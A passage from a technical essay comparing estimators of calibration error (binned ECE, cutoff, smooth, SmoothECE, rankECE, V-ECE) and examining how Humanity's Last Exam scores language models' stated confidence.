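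They also show that adding a small random amount to each confidence before the model reports it guarantees a smooth curve, because the noise blends the accuracies of neighbouring values. On three classification tasks, noise on a scale of about 1.6 points had almost no effect on discrimination. But the bound applies only to the model with added noise. In the two-question example, noise of this size would reduce the error from almost 50 points to about one, so a good result for the noisy model would not show that the original was calibrated.

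### Using only a few confidence values

If a model reports only a few distinct confidences, such as multiples of 10%, the tester can give each value its own bin. The binned error then equals the true error, so the tester can estimate the true error directly.

For independent answers and bins fixed in advance, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that

ECE + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

is at least as large as the binned error with probability 1 − δ or more. The table applies this with δ = 0.05 to perfectly calibrated models with confidences near 80%. One model uses ten distinct values equally often, and the other's confidences vary continuously.

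| Answers | Typical bound, ten values | Any valid bound, continuous values |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | usually at least 32 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | usually at least 32 points |
| 100,000 | 1.1 points | usually at least 32 points |

The bound covers only the average error. A confidence value that the model uses in 1% of its answers could be off by 50 percentage points and add only half a point to that average.

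A developer can obtain such a model by rounding the confidences. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that some form of binning is necessary and sufficient for a recalibration method to guarantee calibration without assumptions about the data. The guarantee covers only the rounded confidences, so users must see those. Language models often state round numbers anyway, but their token probabilities vary continuously.

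### Testable and actionable measures

A tester can also replace the true calibration error with a weaker measure. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) sets out two requirements for such a measure. It is testable if a finite sample is enough to estimate it reliably for any model and population, and actionable if a small value guarantees that people who rely on the model's confidences will make good decisions.

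In the basic decision problem, a user chooses between two options, such as accepting or rejecting an answer. Accepting a wrong answer incurs a loss of τ, and rejecting a right one incurs a loss of 1 − τ. The best policy is to accept when the chance of being right is at least τ, so a user who trusts the model accepts when its confidence is at least τ. The true L1 error is actionable because it is an upper bound on how much this user's average loss exceeds that of the best possible rule based on the same confidences. However, the impossibility theorem shows that the true L1 error is not testable.

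Distance from calibration is the smallest average change to the confidences that would make the model perfectly calibrated. A tester can estimate it without assumptions, and the same is true of the related smooth calibration error, which *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025) uses because ECE is discontinuous and difficult to estimate. But a small distance does not protect the user from bad decisions. In an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, a model is right 75% of the time and reports 74.9% confidence on every right answer and 75.1% on every wrong one. Changing each confidence by a tenth of a percentage point would make the model perfectly calibrated, yet a user with τ = 0.75 would accept all the wrong answers and reject all the right ones. The user's average loss would be 0.375, twice the loss from accepting every answer.

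### Cutoff calibration

Rossellini and colleagues propose a compromise called cutoff calibration error:

max over intervals I of |E[(Y − f(X)) × 1{f(X) in I}]|,

where 1{f(X) in I} is 1 if the confidence lies in I and 0 otherwise. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) To estimate it, the tester picks a range of confidence, subtracts the expected number of right answers in that range from the actual number, and divides by the total number of answers. The estimate is the largest absolute result over all possible ranges.

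This estimate does not require the tester to choose any bins. For the ten answers used earlier to illustrate ECE, the worst range of confidence runs from 56% to 93%. Going by their confidences, 5.24 of the seven answers in that range should be right, but only four are, so the estimate is (5.24 − 4)/10, or 12.4 percentage points.

In the example with 74.9% and 75.1%, the cutoff error is about 19 points, so it detects the problem that distance from calibration misses. It is also useful for decisions in a limited sense, because switching to any other rule that preserves the order of the confidences, such as a different threshold, would reduce the user's loss by at most twice the cutoff error.

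The estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for every model, where n is the number of answers, but the proven bound on that error is loose. With 10,000 answers, the bound guarantees only that the estimate is within 22 percentage points of the true value with 95% probability. Reducing that margin to two points would take about 1.3 million answers. Typical errors are much smaller. For a calibrated model with confidences near 80%, the true value is zero, and a random-walk approximation gives an average estimate of about 0.6 points from 10,000 answers.

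Cutoff error can still miss errors that alternate quickly. Chatterjee and Barber describe a model that switches between 20 points underconfident and 20 points overconfident from one confidence band to the next. With 50 equally common bands, its L1 error is 20 points, but its cutoff error is only 0.4 points because the errors in neighbouring bands cancel. To exploit this pattern, a user would have to accept answers only in every other band. Rossellini and colleagues consider such rules an unrealistic standard, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain was between 20% and 50%.

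Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that ruling out these alternatives weakens what calibration promises. They also write that order-preserving rules capture only a general upward or downward bias, not over- or underconfidence. This second claim is too strong, because cutoff error measures each range separately. For example, the earlier model that is eight points underconfident at 82% and eight points overconfident at 88% has a cutoff error of four points.

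They prove that no testable measure can protect users who act on the exact confidence in every possible decision. Their own measure allows every alternative rule but changes how the user acts. Roughly, the user rounds the confidence, then treats the rounded value as a true probability. The advantage is that users control how they round, whereas nobody can check the shape of a model's errors.

### Do jagged models occur in practice?

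A developer could object, with good support, that curves with millions of jumps are unlikely to occur with real classifiers. Ciosek and colleagues argue that training teaches a classifier to separate positive cases from negative ones, so higher scores should generally mean a higher chance of a positive. Chatterjee and Barber call limited total variation a mild assumption in practice. In simulations by Ciosek and colleagues, ordinary ECE was competitive with the certified methods for three of four calibration curves, but its error on the fourth stayed large however much data they added.

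The argument from training is weaker for a language model that writes its confidence as a number, because its training may not have rewarded it for separating right answers from wrong ones. Data can refute the assumption that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, for instance by showing a clear drop between two well-filled bins, but cannot confirm it, because smaller drops could be hidden inside the bins. Ciosek and colleagues note that no finite sample can verify limited total variation, even without noise, and Kumar and colleagues say the same of smoothness.

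Jaggedness can also follow from the definition of calibration. Błasiok and colleagues point out that a neural network is likely to give every input a different value. If the model also always answers a given question the same way, then in any finite set of questions, each confidence value belongs to a single answer that is always right or always wrong. Under a literal reading of the definition, a model with about 80% confidence and 80% accuracy would then have a true L1 error of about 32 points. They conclude that ECE is likely to greatly overstate the distance from calibration in this setting.

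Assuming a smooth curve is therefore partly a decision about what to measure. The tester treats the questions as a sample from a larger population in which answers with similar confidences are about equally likely to be right. This is usually sensible, because a user could exploit jumps in the curve only by knowing in advance which answers were right. For continuous confidences near 80%, a tester who makes no assumptions could hardly ever certify an error below 32 points, while one who assumes a smooth curve could certify an error of a few points, given enough data. A developer who reports the lower figure should state the assumption too, for example "below three points, provided that accuracy never falls as confidence rises".

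## Estimators that do without bins

Several calibration measures avoid sorting answers into bins. Most of them don't estimate the true calibration error, so the same model can look excellent on one and poor on another. The earlier model that is eight points underconfident at 82% confidence and eight points overconfident at 88% shows how much they can differ. It uses both confidence levels equally often and has a true squared error of 0.0064. We call it the crossing model because its accuracy falls from 90% to 80% as its confidence rises.

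### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues define the smallest average change that would calibrate a model as

distance from calibration = min over calibrated g of E|f(X) − g(X)|.

Replacing every confidence with the model's overall accuracy always produces a calibrated model, so the model's distance from calibration is at most the size of that change. The crossing model is right 85% of the time, and changing every confidence to 85% moves each one by 3 points. Its distance is therefore at most 3 points, although its L1 error is 8 points.

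Confidences and outcomes alone do not determine the distance. Suppose a model reports 60% on half its answers and 40% on the other half, and is right half the time at both levels. If the test has only two questions, one at each level, and the model gets each right on half of its attempts, the only calibrated choice is 50% for both, and the distance is 10 points. But suppose the test has thousands of questions, each of which the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Lowering the confidence from 60% to 40% on some wrong answers, and raising it from 40% to 60% on equally many right ones, can make both levels accurate. This requires changing the confidence on a tenth of all answers by 20 points each, so the distance is at most 2 points.

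Błasiok and colleagues therefore define a lower distance, which is roughly the smallest true distance consistent with the data. The true distance is at least the lower distance and at most a constant times its square root. They prove that no measure based only on confidences and outcomes can improve on this kind of square-root approximation.

### Smooth calibration error

The smooth calibration error approximates the lower distance and is easier to compute. Take any weighting w that assigns each confidence a number between −1 and 1 and changes by at most one point for every point of confidence. Then

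smooth calibration error = max over w of E[w(f(X)) × (Y − f(X))].

If a model is five points overconfident on every answer, a weight of −1 throughout gives a smooth error of 5 points, the same as the L1 error. For the crossing model, matching the L1 error would require a weight of +1 at 82% and −1 at 88%. But the weights at those two levels can differ by at most 0.06, so the smooth error is 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.06 = 0.0024, or about a quarter of a point.

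The smooth error lies between half the lower distance and twice the lower distance, so a smooth error of 0.02 means that the lower distance is at most 0.04. The true distance is at most four times the square root of the lower distance, which here gives a bound of 0.8. That bound is too loose to help in practice. If a model has 80% accuracy and confidences between 60% and 100%, reporting 80% throughout would calibrate it without moving any confidence by more than 0.2, so the true distance is at most 0.2 whatever the smooth error is.

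Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, restate a theorem that gives the smooth error a more practical meaning. Consider corrections that add to each confidence an amount that changes gradually with confidence, and let G be the largest reduction in the Brier score that such a correction can achieve. Then

(smooth error)² ≤ G ≤ 2 × smooth error.

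With a smooth error of 0.02, G is between 0.0004 and 0.04. For the crossing model, the best gradual correction is to report 85% throughout, which lowers the Brier score by 0.0039. Reporting 90% instead of 82%, and 80% instead of 88%, would lower it by 0.0064, but that correction changes too abruptly to count as gradual.

Błasiok and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for computing the smooth error from a sample. The algorithm picks the weights that make the error largest on that sample, so chance tends to raise the estimate, as it does with ECE. They recommend that testers who want to keep their bins shift all the boundaries by the same random amount and add the average bin width to the binned error. Sampling noise aside, the total is an upper bound on the distance from calibration, but a loose one. With bins ten points wide, a binned error of 2 points becomes a bound of 12 points.

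### SmoothECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran's SmoothECE replaces bins with a moving average. Lane explains that it smooths the residuals (each answer's outcome minus its confidence), whereas a different metric of the same name smooths the outcomes. Both metrics differ from the smooth calibration error.

Berta and colleagues describe the procedure. The analyst places each residual on the confidence scale at its answer's confidence and spreads it out with a bell curve K of standard deviation σ, called the bandwidth. Any part of a curve that would extend past 0 or 1 folds back into the range. The analyst then adds up the curves, takes the absolute value at each point t, and integrates:

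smECE(σ) = (1/n) ∫ |Σ K(t − f(X_i)) × (Y_i − f(X_i))| dt.

A small bandwidth lets few residuals cancel, and a large one lets many cancel. To avoid an arbitrary choice, SmoothECE uses the bandwidth that equals the resulting error, σ = smECE(σ), which a computer can find by repeatedly halving a search interval. With unlimited data, the crossing model would have these values:

| Bandwidth (points) | Smoothed error (points) |
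|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 |
| 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.9 |

SmoothECE would therefore be 4.2 points. The bandwidth doesn't affect the result when a model is overconfident by the same amount everywhere, because no residuals cancel on average.

Some users fix the bandwidth instead. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, set it to 0.05 when they measured the calibration of language models on up to 10,000 questions per dataset. They wanted a figure that behaves like ECE with bins five points wide, so that readers could compare it with earlier work. The cost is a weaker guarantee:

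lower distance − σ ≤ smECE(σ) ≤ (1 + 1/σ) × lower distance.

At a bandwidth of 0.05, a reported value of 0.02 means only that the lower distance is at most 0.07. Under the usual rule, the bandwidth σ would also be 0.02 and the limit would be 0.04. With the bandwidth fixed at 0.05, even a reported value of zero is compatible with a lower distance of 0.05. The two versions can also give different numbers for the same answers, so a paper that reports SmoothECE needs to state the bandwidth.

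Smoothing does not remove noise bias. For a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly between 60% and 100%, a rough calculation gives an average SmoothECE of about 2 points from 1,000 answers and 1 point from 10,000. Fixing the bandwidth at 0.05 lowers these to about 1.4 and 0.4 points, because a wider curve averages over more answers.

### Cumulative differences

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, who proved that binned error has a noise floor, propose measures based on a running total. The analyst sorts the answers by confidence and adds up the residuals one at a time. Six answers are enough to show how this works:

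| Confidence | 60% | 65% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Residual | 0.40 | −0.65 | −0.80 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.95 |
| Running total | 0.40 | −0.25 | −1.05 | −0.90 | −0.80 | −1.75 |

One measure divides the running total's largest distance from zero by the number of answers, which gives 1.75/6 = 0.29. Another divides the range between the highest and lowest totals, including the starting value of zero, by the number of answers, which gives (0.40 + 1.75)/6 = 0.36. This second measure equals the estimate of cutoff calibration error that Rossellini and colleagues use. On a plot of the running total, overconfidence appears as a long downward slope and underconfidence as an upward one.

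If the model is calibrated, the running total is a random walk with no drift. With confidences near 80%, its largest distance from zero averages about 1.6 points for 1,000 answers and 0.5 points for 10,000. These measures therefore overstate the miscalibration of well-calibrated models, but by a known amount, and a tester can compute a p-value from them without choosing bins. If a model has accuracy near 80% and is five points overconfident on every answer, a test based on the largest distance needs about 530 questions for 80% power. The test of average overconfidence needs slightly fewer, and the ten-group Hosmer-Lemeshow test needs about twice as many.

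Unlike the test of average overconfidence, the cumulative test can also detect the crossing model, whose total rises to 4 points and then returns to zero. But it can miss errors that alternate quickly, as cutoff error can.

### rankECE

RankECE, a rank-based estimator by Chatterjee and Barber, can detect many of these errors. If two independent answers have exactly the same confidence, then on average the product of their residuals equals the squared gap between accuracy and confidence at that level. Exact matches are rare when confidences vary continuously, so rankECE uses answers with neighbouring confidences. The analyst sorts the answers by confidence, multiplies each residual by the next one, adds the products, and divides by n.

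For the six answers above, the products are −0.26, 0.52, −0.12, 0.015 and −0.095. They add up to 0.06, so the estimate is 0.06/6 = 0.010, equivalent to an RMS error of 10 points. With so few answers, the estimate is mostly noise. If the answer at 80% had been right instead of wrong, it would have been −0.073.

Chatterjee and Barber prove that the expected value of rankECE lies between zero and the true squared error. With at least four answers, it is zero only if the model is perfectly calibrated. Their alternating model, which is always 20 points under- or overconfident, has a true squared error of 0.04. If the pattern repeats 25 times across the confidence range, the binned error with ten bins is at most 0.016, even with unlimited data, while the expected rankECE with 2,000 answers is at least 0.0295.

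Another experiment tested four sentiment classifiers on samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews, drawn from a set of 50,000. For all four models, rankECE was closer to the reference value than binned estimates were. Ten bins worked well for two models but not for the other two, and using one bin for every 20 reviews gave errors that stayed too high however large the sample was. The true calibration error was unknown. The reference value was a debiased binned estimate from all 50,000 reviews, so the experiment shows only agreement with that estimate.

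The fine resolution makes rankECE noisy. For a calibrated model with confidences near 80%, the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.16/√n, or 0.005 with 1,000 answers. A uniform error of five points is only 0.0025 when squared, so detecting it with 80% power would take about 25,000 questions, almost 50 times as many as the cumulative test requires. The guarantee that holds for every model is even weaker. With 10,000 answers, it ensures only that the estimate is within 0.031 of its expected value with 95% probability.

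The basic formula also assumes that no two answers have the same confidence. Stated confidences are very often tied, and the order of the tied answers would then affect the result. Anyone testing stated confidences would need the extended definition that Chatterjee and Barber provide for ties.

### V-ECE

V-ECE, from Berta and colleagues, starts from the idea that a miscalibrated model leaves room for improvement. If someone can learn a correction from some of the answers and it improves the confidences of others, the size of the improvement shows how miscalibrated the model was. The procedure has four steps:

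1. Split the answers at random into five folds.
2. Fit a recalibration function g on four folds, which predicts from an answer's confidence how likely it is to be right.
3. Apply g to the fifth fold and measure how much it improves a proper score.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the fifth one, and average the results.

For the squared error, the improvement is the reduction in the Brier score. No fixed proper score works for the L1 error, so Berta and colleagues use one that depends on the original confidence. In effect, each answer contributes Y − f(X) if g is above the model's confidence and f(X) − Y if g is below it. The V-ECE estimate is the average contribution.

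Suppose a model reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. Its L1 error is 0.20 and its squared error is 0.04. The expected estimates depend on what g has learned:

| Value of g | Estimate of L1 error | Estimate of squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 85% | 0.20 | 0.0175 |
| 95% | −0.20 | −0.0225 |

The L1 estimate is exact as long as g is on the correct side of the model's confidence, while the squared estimate is exact only if g is correct. In the crossing model, the best recalibration function that never falls as confidence rises would be a constant 85%. This is on the correct side at both confidence levels, so V-ECE would recover the full L1 error of 8 points. Its squared estimate would be only 0.0039, compared with a true value of 0.0064.

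A poor g can only lower the expected estimate, so the expected value of V-ECE is at or below the true error. This guarantee requires held-out folds, because an analyst who fits g and evaluates it on the same answers will mistake some of the noise for miscalibration, as happens with ordinary ECE. Berta and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator of the L1 error exists, even for a model that always reports 50% confidence. The expected value of any estimator based on n such answers is a polynomial in the model's accuracy, but the true error has a sharp corner at 50% accuracy, so no polynomial can equal it.

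Estimates can be negative, and Berta and colleagues replace those with zero. This breaks the guarantee, but only by about the size of the sampling noise. For a calibrated model with 1,000 answers and confidences near 80%, the average V-ECE after this replacement is about 0.5 points, compared with 3.2 points for ECE with ten bins.

The same fitted g can separate overconfidence from underconfidence. It can also give an error that ignores gaps below a chosen tolerance, which is useful if small gaps do not matter.

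### A benchmark with known errors

Testing an estimator requires models whose true calibration error is known. To create them, Berta and colleagues trained eight kinds of model on each of 22 datasets with two possible outcomes, producing 176 classifiers. For each classifier, they fitted a separate AI model to real outcomes to learn how accuracy varied with confidence. They treated this curve as the truth and drew new outcomes from it three times. The median true L1 error was 0.012, and the test sets had between 947 and 9,632 cases.

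Most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same data overestimated the L1 error in 69% to 98% of draws, compared with 13% to 34% for the V-ECE variants. The default V-ECE recovered a median of 84% of the L1 error but only 37% of the squared error. This gap is expected, because recovering the L1 error requires only finding whether the true rate is above or below the stated confidence, while recovering the squared error requires finding the rate itself.

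Binned estimators sometimes matched V-ECE. On the L1 error, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the default V-ECE, and a simpler V-ECE variant was slightly better than both. In the paper's appendix, which gives somewhat different results, V-ECE recovered 48% of the squared error and beat equal-mass bins on the L1 error, but tied with the debiased binned estimator on the squared error.

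V-ECE estimated a model's error best, but SmoothECE was better at ranking models. Berta and colleagues ranked the eight models for each dataset by estimated L1 error and compared the ranking with the true order. The average rank correlation was 0.73 for SmoothECE and 0.62 for V-ECE. SmoothECE usually overestimated the error, but overestimating it by the same amount for all eight models doesn't change their order.

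These results may not carry over to language models. All the classifiers predicted outcomes from tables of data, such as records of bank customers, and their confidences usually took many different values. A language model that mostly reports 85%, 90% or 95% gives the recalibration function only a few points to learn from, so an estimator with one bin for each value might do just as well. The learned curves may also be rougher than the real ones, which would make the errors harder to recover. Most of the classifiers were well calibrated, so the benchmark provides little evidence about models with errors of ten or twenty points.

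### The direction of the error

The estimators differ in what they measure and in the direction of their typical error:

| Estimator | What it targets | Typical direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Binned ECE | True L1 error | High from noise, low from cancellation |
| Smooth calibration error | Lower distance, within a factor of two | High from noise |
| SmoothECE | Lower distance, more loosely | High from noise |
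| Cumulative range | Cutoff calibration error | High from noise |
| rankECE | True squared error | Low on average |
| V-ECE | True L1 or squared error | Low on average |

An estimate that errs low can reveal miscalibration. If V-ECE is 6 points on a large test set, far more than chance would produce, the true L1 error is probably about 6 points or more. But a value near zero cannot rule out miscalibration by itself, because the recalibration function may not have captured the pattern. The estimator is also guaranteed to err low only on average over many samples, so a single estimate can be too high, as the V-ECE variants were in up to a third of draws.

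A low SmoothECE or cumulative measure cannot certify that a model's true L1 error is small, because these estimates err high relative to weaker targets. A low value is evidence that the model is close to a calibrated one or that its errors largely cancel over ranges of confidence. The crossing model, for example, has a smooth error of 0.24 points but an L1 error of 8. By the impossibility theorem, no estimator can close this gap without assumptions.

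### What a small smooth error means for decisions

A small smooth error, like a small distance from calibration, does not guarantee that users can safely act on a model's confidence. Suppose a user of the crossing model accepts answers with at least 85% confidence and rejects the rest, and that the loss is 0.85 for accepting a wrong answer and 0.15 for rejecting a right one. The user accepts the answers at 88% confidence, of which 80% are right, and rejects those at 82%, of which 90% are right, so the average loss is 0.1525. The average loss would fall to 0.1275 if the user accepted every answer, and to 0.1025 if the user rejected the answers at 88% and accepted those at 82%.

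*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) attributes the problem to the fact that smooth measures barely change when confidence shifts slightly, while the same shift can flip a decision if it crosses a threshold. In the paper's version of the earlier two-question example, a forecast gives a 50.01% chance of rain on every dry day and 49.99% on every rainy day. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% is therefore wrong every day.

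*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) proposed a measure for this purpose, the calibration decision loss. It is the most that any user could lose by trusting the model instead of using the best rule based on the same confidences, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. The umbrella forecast has a loss of 1, the maximum possible, and a true L1 error of about 0.5. Bairaktari and colleagues note that the loss is never more than twice the true L1 error. Hartline and colleagues state this bound without the factor of two, but their own umbrella example contradicts that version.

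A small distance from calibration offers some protection if someone adjusts the confidences before using them. Hartline and colleagues add random noise to each confidence, which blends nearby values so that users can no longer exploit tiny differences or be misled by them. If the distance is ε before the noise is added, the L1 error and the decision loss afterward are at most proportional to √ε. Noise of size s shifts each confidence by about s and leaves an error of about ε/s, and the bound comes from setting s = √ε, which makes the two equal. They prove that no method that adjusts each confidence separately can improve on this rate. Ignoring constants, a distance of 1 point allows a decision loss of about 10 points, and limiting the loss to 1 point requires a distance of 0.01 points.

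The same limit affects developers who optimize a smooth measure first and make the confidences safe for decisions afterwards. Hartline and colleagues study forecasters who make T predictions in sequence while an adversary chooses the outcomes. Methods that target the decision loss directly can reduce it to roughly T^(−1/2), but correcting a forecast that has a small distance from calibration can't guarantee a loss below roughly T^(−1/3). After a million predictions, these rates are 0.001 and 0.01, again ignoring constants.

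rankECE comes with a guarantee for decisions, but only against a limited set of alternative rules. With 10,000 answers and an expected rankECE of 0.0025, a user who trusts the confidences loses at most about 0.064 more than with the best rule that preserves or reverses their order. The crossing model illustrates why reversed rules matter, since its user would do best by accepting only the less confident answers.

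A low binned error can also limit users' losses if they round the model's confidences as Bairaktari and colleagues propose. Suppose a user rounds each confidence down to a multiple of a fixed step and makes a decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. The user then loses at most twice the L1 error of the rounded values, compared with the best rule based on those values. If that error is 2 percentage points, the loss is at most 0.04. The guarantee fails if the developer measures the error after rounding but users act on the original confidences.

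## What is being measured when a language model states its confidence

A calibration estimator needs a list of confidences and a record of which answers were right. To produce these for a language model, the tester chooses the questions, writes a prompt that asks for a confidence, and decides how to grade the answers and whether to ask each question once or many times. Each of these choices can change the calibration error, sometimes by more than the choice of estimator does.

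Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a good case to examine because its leaderboard lists a calibration error for nearly every model.

### How Humanity's Last Exam produces a score

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,500 questions. For each one, the model is prompted to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, in that order. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then marks the answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer, and copies out the stated confidence. If the response contains no confidence, o3-mini is instructed to record 100.

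That rule can affect a model's calibration score. Suppose a model is right half the time, and 100 of its 2,500 responses lack a confidence. The judge records 100% for all of them, which is 50 points above the model's accuracy. Even if the other 2,400 answers were perfectly calibrated, these 100 would give the model an RMS calibration error of 10 points. *Humanity's Last Exam*, the documentation for a version of the benchmark in the UK government's Inspect Evals collection, contains the same rule.

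The reported score is the RMS calibration error, with the answers sorted by confidence into bins of 100 answers each. Because the bin size is fixed, a longer test does not reduce the noise in each bin. A perfectly calibrated model with confidences near 50% would have an expected error of about 5 percentage points, regardless of the number of questions.

### A bin that may be missing

Phan and colleagues credit the calculation to code by Dan Hendrycks and others, from a 2022 paper on image classifiers. The pytorch-ood library, which is for detecting unfamiliar inputs, includes a function credited to another of Hendrycks's repositories (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*). The function's default bin size is also 100. Because of a bug, the loop that adds up the bins stops one bin early and leaves out the most confident answers.

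With 2,500 answers, the function leaves out the top 100. With 100 to 199 answers, there is only one bin, so the function returns a calibration error of zero no matter how badly calibrated the model is.

The bug in this copy does not prove that HLE's own script has it, but some published HLE results look as if they came from a calculation that left out confident answers. When every answer counts, the RMS error can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The results that Han and colleagues published in April 2025 break this rule:

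| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference | Published RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 55% | 20.3% | 34.7 | 34 |
| o4-mini | 77% | 18.1% | 58.9 | 57 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 96% | 13.4% | 82.6 | 80 |
| o1 | 93% | 8.0% | 85.0 | 83 |

Rounding could explain the result for o3, but not for the other three models. If o1 was equally overconfident across all its answers, leaving out 100 of the 2,500 would lower its error from 85.0 to 83.3, which fits the published figure. Other explanations are possible. For example, Han and colleagues may have calculated the averages and the errors from slightly different sets of responses. Finding out which explanation is right would require the script that produced the scores.

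If the leaderboard's scores omit the last bin, the effect on high scores is limited. A reported error of 39 could mean a full error of at most 44, and only if the top 100 answers were all wrong at 100% confidence. A low score could be much further off, because the missing bin could contain most of the error.

### A score without an interval

On 24 November 2026, the top model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.80 ± 1.94% and a calibration error of 39. The leaderboard gives a 95% interval for every accuracy figure but none for calibration error. It reports no calibration error for two of its 55 entries, including Sonnet 5.5 in fourth place.

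If a model is overconfident in nearly every bin, its calibration error falls by about one point for each point that its accuracy rises, so the two figures have similar uncertainty. The calibration error of 39 is therefore uncertain by about two points either way, not counting bias in the estimate or grading mistakes.

The models in second and third place had nearly the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51. Neither chance nor accuracy can explain a difference that large. Chance could easily explain the difference between the models in fifth and seventh place, which had errors of 51 and 50.

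### How accuracy drives the score

Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in every answer. If it is right 8% of the time, its calibration error is 82 percentage points. If a later version also reports 90% every time but is right 74% of the time, its error is 16 points. The later version is much better calibrated, but it still has no discrimination, because it reports the same confidence for right and wrong answers.

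The leaderboard shows the same tendency. Every model with an accuracy below 10% had a calibration error between 69 and 89, while models above 30% had errors between 20 and 57 where one was listed. One model with an accuracy of 8.12% had an error of 82, which it would get if it always reported 90% confidence. The third-placed model had an error of 51, which it would get if it always reported 97%. It could therefore have been more confident than the first model on every question and still had a much lower calibration error.

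Han and colleagues tested whether o3's low error reflected real information in its confidences. They kept each model's answers but replaced its confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100:

| Model | Error with its own confidence | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 83 | 45 |

o3 did not do significantly better than chance, although its improvement over o1 looks large. Its confidences were spread almost evenly over the scale, and Han and colleagues saw no strong relationship between confidence and accuracy. The random baseline looks too low, because at o3's accuracy, random confidences should give an error of about 42, or about 39 without the last bin.

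Beating random numbers would not have shown much anyway. If o3 had reported 20% on every question, its error would have been about 4 points, almost all of it noise. Han and colleagues found some sign, however, that the models' confidence varies with difficulty. o3's average confidence was 84% on GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems, and 55% on HLE.

### Comparing models at equal accuracy

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy affects comparisons between models. It compared small models with large ones, and the same models with and without extended reasoning, on five benchmarks. Across 40 comparisons, the larger a model's advantage in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's (correlation −0.67, 95% interval −0.81 to −0.45).

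They propose three ways to control for accuracy:

- *Matching questions.* Compare the models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. This kept a median of 78% of the questions.
- *Reweighting answers.* Give one model's right and wrong answers different weights, so that its weighted accuracy equals the other model's.
- *Sharing answers.* Ask both models to judge the same pool of answers, made up of those that each of them gave.

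Reweighting is the method they recommend as the default. If model A has accuracy a and model B has a lower accuracy b, each of A's right answers gets weight b/a and each wrong one gets (1 − b)/(1 − a). Suppose that A is right 80% of the time and B 50%. A's right answers then count 0.625 times each and its wrong answers 2.5 times. If each model always reports the same confidence, the results are:

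| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Confidence | 90% | 85% |
| Ordinary error | 10 points | 35 points |
| Error at 50% accuracy | 40 points | 35 points |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues use the term "ranking reversal" for cases where one model looks better calibrated than another on the ordinary measure but worse after reweighting. In comparisons of small and large models, the share of reversals ranged from 0% to 53%, depending on the metric, the source of confidence and the control method. In comparisons with and without extended reasoning, it reached 65%. The model with the lower ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) still ranked better under all three control methods in only 28% of 120 cases.

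Some of these reversals could be due to chance, since a small difference can easily change sign. When the researchers resampled the questions, the typical reversal appeared in about 92% of resamples. They tested only open models, so the rates could differ for the commercial models on the HLE leaderboard.

Controlling for accuracy also changes what the test measures. A model that reports 80% confidence on every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but after reweighting to 50% accuracy, it has a calibration error of 30 points. The method penalizes it for being more confident than a less accurate model, although calibration requires it to be. Matching questions has a similar drawback because it selects questions by their outcomes, which were not available to the model when it stated its confidence.

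A reversal therefore shows that the model with the lower ordinary error was more confident on its wrong answers, less confident on its right ones, or both. It does not show that the ordinary ranking was wrong about calibration. Ordinary error on relevant questions is still the right measure for a claim about a single model. But a developer who says that a new model is better at recognizing its own mistakes needs more evidence than a fall in that error.

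### Questions that models had already failed

The choice of questions affects HLE's calibration scores in a way that no estimator can correct. Contributors had to submit questions that several leading models could not answer. According to Phan and colleagues, about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this check, and the check is partly why accuracies on the benchmark are low.

Selecting only questions that a model gets wrong makes it look overconfident even if it is calibrated. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 8,000 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. On a benchmark that contains only the 2,000 questions it got wrong, it would have an accuracy of zero and a calibration error of 80 percentage points.

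Contributors checked their questions against GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, among others. These four had calibration errors between 83 and 89 on the finished benchmark, but those scores are weak evidence of how the same models would do on ordinary questions. The checking probably affects newer models' scores less, and how much depends on how often they make the same mistakes as the old ones.

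Phan and colleagues list models released after the benchmark separately because their developers had access to the questions. A developer could use them to lower a model's average confidence on similar questions, which would improve the model's score without making its confidence more reliable elsewhere.

### The wording of the prompt

On GSM8k, o3 was right 96.7% of the time but had a calibration error of 24, because it sometimes reported very low confidence. The metric squares the gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives such answers a lot of weight. A model with this accuracy that reported 20% confidence on a tenth of its answers would have an error of 24 even if its other answers were perfectly calibrated.

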